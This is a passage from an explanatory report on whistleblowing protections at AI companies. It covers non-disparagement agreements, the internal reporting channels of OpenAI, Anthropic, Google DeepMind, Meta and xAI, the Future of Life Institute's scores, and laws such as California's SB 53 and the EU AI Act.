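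Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned on X that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mills (2026) wrote in *Scoop*, an Axios report based on an interview with him, that the post had over 115 million views. The headline of Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) refers to three years at the lab, but Coxon told Axios he had been at Anthropic for only four months. He had worked at OpenAI before that, which may explain the difference.

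Coxon's Anthropic shares would have started to vest after six months, and he left two months before that. He lost equity he had not yet earned, as people who leave a job early usually do. Axios's headline says that he "gave up his equity", which could wrongly suggest a penalty like the one OpenAI threatened. Coxon mentioned the lost equity to show that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

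Coxon does not appear to have said publicly whether Anthropic offered him severance or asked him to sign anything. He criticized the company over safety, the one subject on which it had promised not to enforce its agreements. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, and that he worried about what the pressure to race would lead it to do. His case is therefore a poor guide to how Anthropic would treat a former employee who attacked it over something else.

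## How can staff report a danger, and what is known of Google DeepMind and the others?

Even an employee who is free to criticise their company may have no safe way to report a danger there. Mara's company could sue her for telling a reporter about the skipped test, even if she had never signed a non-disparagement clause. She needs someone she is allowed to tell, and protection from punishment for doing so.

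In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for this in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The letter grew out of Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit papers, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders who speak up. Bullock and Arnold (2025) quote the letter's main legal argument, that ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signers involved no lawbreaking.

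If Mara's company had promised the test only in a voluntary policy, skipping it was probably legal in 2024, so a law that protects people who report crimes would not have helped her. The signers wanted companies to set up an anonymous process for current and former staff to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.

### OpenAI's policy and its revision

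OpenAI opened its anonymous Integrity Line, the hotline Stein-Perlman had asked about, in April 2024. It published a Raising Concerns Policy that October, after the controversy over its exit papers. The first version of the policy (OpenAI, 2024) let staff report to a manager, HR, the legal team or the Integrity Line, and banned retaliation even if a concern turned out to be unfounded. It also stated that it did not prohibit anyone from going to the SEC or any other agency that enforces the law.

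The first version was weakest on dangers that broke no rule. OpenAI promised to investigate misconduct, including breaches of its own AI safety policies. But it treated concerns about research plans or product launches as complaints about business decisions, and sent them to the teams in charge of those decisions.

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a news report from December 2025, said the policy was general and offered few specific guarantees. It also noted that the reporting channels ran through OpenAI's legal team, which would have to defend the company if a complaint led to a dispute.

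OpenAI revised the policy on 12 January 2026 and fixed part of this. OpenAI (2026) now defines an "AI safety concern" as any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, other people or society, so the reporter no longer has to identify a broken rule. The compliance team, not the legal team, runs the Integrity Line, reviews these concerns and can take them to senior leaders or the board's safety and security committee. Staff may also go to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first, and the policy mentions the California attorney general's hotline for reports of potentially catastrophic safety problems.

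OpenAI still gives safety concerns weaker treatment than misconduct. Someone who reports harassment or fraud can expect an acknowledgement within two business days and, in normal circumstances, an update within 30 days. Someone who reports a dangerous model gets no deadline, only a promise that the compliance team will say when its review has ended. The review is meant to check that the right people are making the decision with enough information, and OpenAI states that it is not a formal investigation. If the team is satisfied on both points, it may leave the decision alone. This is a reasonable way to handle honest disagreements among experts, but it offers little to an employee who distrusts the people responsible for the decision.

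The policy gives much less protection to people who go public. OpenAI lists leaks to the media as an example of misconduct. In an appendix for the European Union, it accepts that the law may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public or a failure by the authorities to act on an earlier report. In a post accompanying the revision, OpenAI (2026) added that confidentiality agreements still bar current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures the law protects.

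### Anthropic's reporting line

Anthropic's anonymous line was for reports that the company had broken its RSP. When forum users asked in July 2024 how it worked, Hatfield-Dodds described the steps he would take. A two-page internal policy linked to a reporting platform run by an outside company. The link worked for anyone who had it, so an employee could use a personal computer or report after leaving the company. The reporter would describe the problem, attach documents if they wished, and receive a random password they could use to return, add information and exchange messages.

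He admitted that no software can hide who wrote a report if only one person could have known the facts in it. The company can work out who it was, and that person has to rely on the promise not to retaliate.

Reports went by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then McCandlish, the executive in charge of carrying out the RSP. Anyone who did not trust him could report to the board instead, where Daniela Amodei would handle it. She is Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. One forum user objected that staff with a complaint about the chief executive would want a board member other than the two siblings. Hatfield-Dodds thought complaining to her about her brother would be fine, but he saw why someone might find it uncomfortable. He said he would email another board member in that situation, and would suggest adding this as an option.

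Another user asked whether any board member was independent enough of the Amodeis to give such a complaint a fair hearing. Hatfield-Dodds replied that personal incentives were an unhelpful way to predict what a board would do. He added that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, would appoint a majority of the board from late 2024. He thus addressed who can dismiss the executives, but did not help an employee choose where to send a report at the time.

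Users also disagreed about whether Anthropic should publish the policy. One could not see how sharing the details would do harm, unless the policy was weak enough to make Anthropic look bad. An Anthropic employee replied that the document mattered less than whether staff saw reporting as a real option, and that internal documents took time to prepare for release and could be misread. The user answered that a company could still publicly describe a good system while having a weak one, but mostly withdrew the suggestion that a secret policy is probably a bad one. The user proposed a compromise: an outside auditor could read the policy and report on it.

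Anthropic published the policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls it partial because it covers only suspected breaches of the RSP and leaves other misconduct to policies that Anthropic had not released. Reports went to Jared Kaplan, the new Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports about him still went to the president, Daniela Amodei. A year and a half earlier, Hatfield-Dodds had said he would suggest a different route for reports about the officer.

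AIWI praised Anthropic for promising to monitor how well the system works, with internal and external reviews, and for publishing without pressure from regulators or a scandal. The second compliment is a little generous, because California had passed a law three months earlier requiring large AI developers to have an anonymous channel, and AIWI itself had been campaigning for publication since July.

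By July 2026, Anthropic listed three channels for safety concerns on its website: an emergency system for harmful uses of its products, a general forum for suggestions, and a line for reporting RSP violations. It described only the last as anonymous, so an employee who sees a danger that the RSP does not mention may have to raise it under their own name.

### The campaign to publish policies

AIWI's campaign, Publish Your Policies, asked companies to publish the full text of their internal whistleblowing policies and regular figures on how the systems perform, such as how many reports arrive, how many are anonymous and how often reporters suffer retaliation. More than 35 signatories joined. When Anthropic published its policy, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral had released nothing or only fragments.

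One company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, told Transformer about the letter but would not name the company, because he was still trying to work with it. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, did not answer Transformer's questions about whether they would publish.

AIWI's case for the campaign rests partly on figures from the SEC. About 75% of people whose reports succeeded there had first reported inside their companies, and 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had done so. The second figure is weak evidence against using internal channels. If most whistleblowers start inside the company, most victims of retaliation will have started there too, and an employer can hardly punish someone whose report it never learns about. The figures do show that internal channels matter, since most people try them first.

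### Google DeepMind

Stein-Perlman questioned the companies in 2024 and got no official answer from Google DeepMind on non-disparagement. Around the same time, a LessWrong user asked whether anyone had evidence that DeepMind or Anthropic definitely did not use such agreements. Anthropic soon turned out to have used them. Nothing similar has come out about Google DeepMind, but that does not show it has no such clauses, because they could be concealed.

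The closest thing to an answer comes from a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. Its *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) asked whether any of a company's agreements contained non-disparagement or confidentiality clauses that could deter staff from disclosing AI risks. Google DeepMind appears to have answered yes, but only for public disclosure, not for reports inside the company or to regulators. Because the question combined the two kinds of clause, this could mean that the company bans criticism or only that it protects secrets, as nearly every company does.

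OpenAI gave the same answer but explained it, saying it had confidentiality clauses but no non-disparagement clauses, except in mutual agreements with particular people. Anthropic apparently answered that it had no such restrictions.

Some former staff have criticised Google DeepMind publicly. One wrote in Transformer about a failed campaign to stop Google signing a deal with the Pentagon, and about quitting when it signed. An engineer of Palestinian heritage has brought a claim in a British employment tribunal, alleging that Google dismissed him unfairly after he protested against its military AI work for Israel. Google disputes his account. Neither case shows what departing staff sign, though the first makes it less likely that the company silences everyone who leaves.

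Google's public code of conduct bans retaliation, and Google DeepMind counted it as a public whistleblowing policy in the survey. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) did not count it as one, because the detailed policies behind the code are internal.

### Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Meta is the only company in this group known to enforce a non-disparagement agreement. Sarah Wynn-Williams, once Facebook's director of global public policy, signed one when she left and later published *Careless People*, a critical memoir. Meta obtained an emergency arbitration order that bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Meta argues that she signed voluntarily and must keep her word. On a London stage in late 2025, she mimed sealing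 her lips whenever the conversation turned to Facebook.

Wynn-Williams did not work on AI, and her case does not show what Meta's AI researchers sign. But an AI researcher who had signed a similar clause would have good reason to take it seriously. The Future of Life Institute noted that the US National Labor Relations Board had also found that earlier Meta clauses on disparagement and confidentiality were unlawfully broad.

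Nobody seems to have published evidence that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, uses non-disparagement clauses, and the company apparently left the survey's question about them blank. When asked which concerns its whistleblowing policy explicitly covered, xAI ticked only violations of laws and regulations, leaving out breaches of its safety framework and safety concerns that involve no policy violation. The *Right to Warn* signers had complained about this gap a year earlier.

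Microsoft is the least documented of the companies. Stein-Perlman never managed to reach it, and the Future of Life Institute doesn't grade it. The institute does mention Microsoft, in a passage on firms that publish yearly statistics, as a large company that is open about its whistleblowing system. That counts in Microsoft's favour on reporting, but it doesn't show what people sign when they leave.

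The table compares the reporting channels at the five companies for which information is available. The entries for Google DeepMind and xAI come from the companies' own survey answers, which outsiders cannot check against a published policy.

| Company | Who receives a report | Anonymous? | Protected outside disclosures | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 | Compliance team, for safety concerns | Yes, with replies | Authorities; the public only where EU law protects it | Banned |
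| Anthropic, from December 2025 | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president | Yes, for RSP breaches | Regulators and AI safety bodies | Banned |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Board, ethics officer, compliance, legal, HR or an outside party | Yes | Claims broad protection | Banned |
| Meta, 2026 | Under a planned AI protocol, the governance function, chief AI officer and head of alignment and risk | Yes, under the planned protocol | Regulators | Banned |
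| xAI, 2025 | Managers, legal or HR | Yes, but with no stated technical safeguards | Regulators | Banned in general terms |

### The Future of Life Institute's scores

The institute has scored whistleblowing policies three times, rating each of many items from 0 to 10. One item is whether a company explicitly states that non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety.

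| Company | Overall, summer 2025 | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Non-disparagement item, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.4 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 7, 10, 9 |
| OpenAI | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 7, 7, 7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.5 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 0, 7, 9 |
| Meta | 2.4 | 2.2 | 4.7 | 0, 0, 0 |
| xAI | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10, 0, 0 |

For comparison, the Future of Life Institute gave an international standard for whistleblowing systems, ISO 37002, an overall score of 8.35 in summer 2025.

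A zero often means only that the institute found no information. xAI's fall from 10 to 0 on the non-disparagement item is therefore weak evidence that it began stopping people from criticizing it in 2025. xAI also ignored the 2026 survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, so the institute scored it on its old answers. Meta's zero is different because the institute also knew about the Wynn-Williams case, though it recorded that case under a separate heading.

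A company can score high on this item and still have non-disparagement clauses. OpenAI scored 7 while keeping mutual agreements with some people. A company could pay every departing employee never to criticise its products, prices or chief executive, and still score 10 if it exempted criticism about safety.

A company can have a good whistleblowing policy without publishing it. Google DeepMind ranks near the top without a public policy because the institute accepts what companies report about their private ones. Meta's overall score more than doubled between winter 2025 and summer 2026, after it completed the survey, which it had not done for at least the previous edition. Part of that increase probably came from Meta disclosing more about its existing practices, and it was still developing some of the protections it described.

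Anthropic's scores show why publication matters. In the 2025 survey, Anthropic claimed broad protection for disclosures to outsiders, in answer to a question that named both journalists and regulators. The Future of Life Institute gave it 10 for protecting responsible disclosure to the media. In 2026, when the institute could read Anthropic's published RSP reporting policy, it gave the company 0. Google DeepMind still has its 10 on that item, but nobody outside the company can check its claim against a policy text.

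The scores also contain at least one likely mistake. The 2026 index gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way reporting, although according to OpenAI's policy, the company can communicate with anonymous reporters through its Integrity Line. With errors of this size, the gaps of a few tenths between the top three companies mean very little. The broader finding that no company scored above 0 in 2026 for measuring whether its system works is more reliable.

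### What the law now protects

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is the first American state law specifically to protect AI whistleblowers. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff, explains that the law applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who tells the authorities that the developer has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law also requires an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported.

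The second ground partly answers the *Right to Warn* complaint, since a danger can qualify even if nobody has broken a law. But the danger has to be both specific and catastrophic. According to Transformer, SB 53 also defines employees more narrowly than SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, and sets a higher bar for what they may disclose. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

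In the European Union, a 2019 directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and the AI Act adds protections for those who report on AI companies. The EU opened a secure online tool for such reports in November 2025. Its code of practice for AI developers lists telling staff about the whistleblower policy every year as an example of a healthy risk culture. The main protections still depend on a breach of EU law, so they may not cover a danger that the law does not yet address. In the United States, Senator Grassley introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but Transformer thought it unlikely to pass soon.

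AIWI identifies two other gaps that matter particularly at AI companies. Legislation does not explicitly protect equity, which makes up much of what staff earn and which OpenAI threatened to take. Some American states also do not consistently protect "duty speech", meaning what people say as part of their job. An employer could therefore punish a safety researcher whose job is to find dangers for reporting one, and argue that the report was ordinary work.

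Mara's legal protection may depend on which document required the skipped test. Anthropic, for example, uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and treats the RSP as voluntary. If the compliance framework required the test, skipping it might violate SB 53, and she could report it to the state. If only the RSP required it, she could use the company's anonymous line, but state law would protect her only if the danger was specific and catastrophic.
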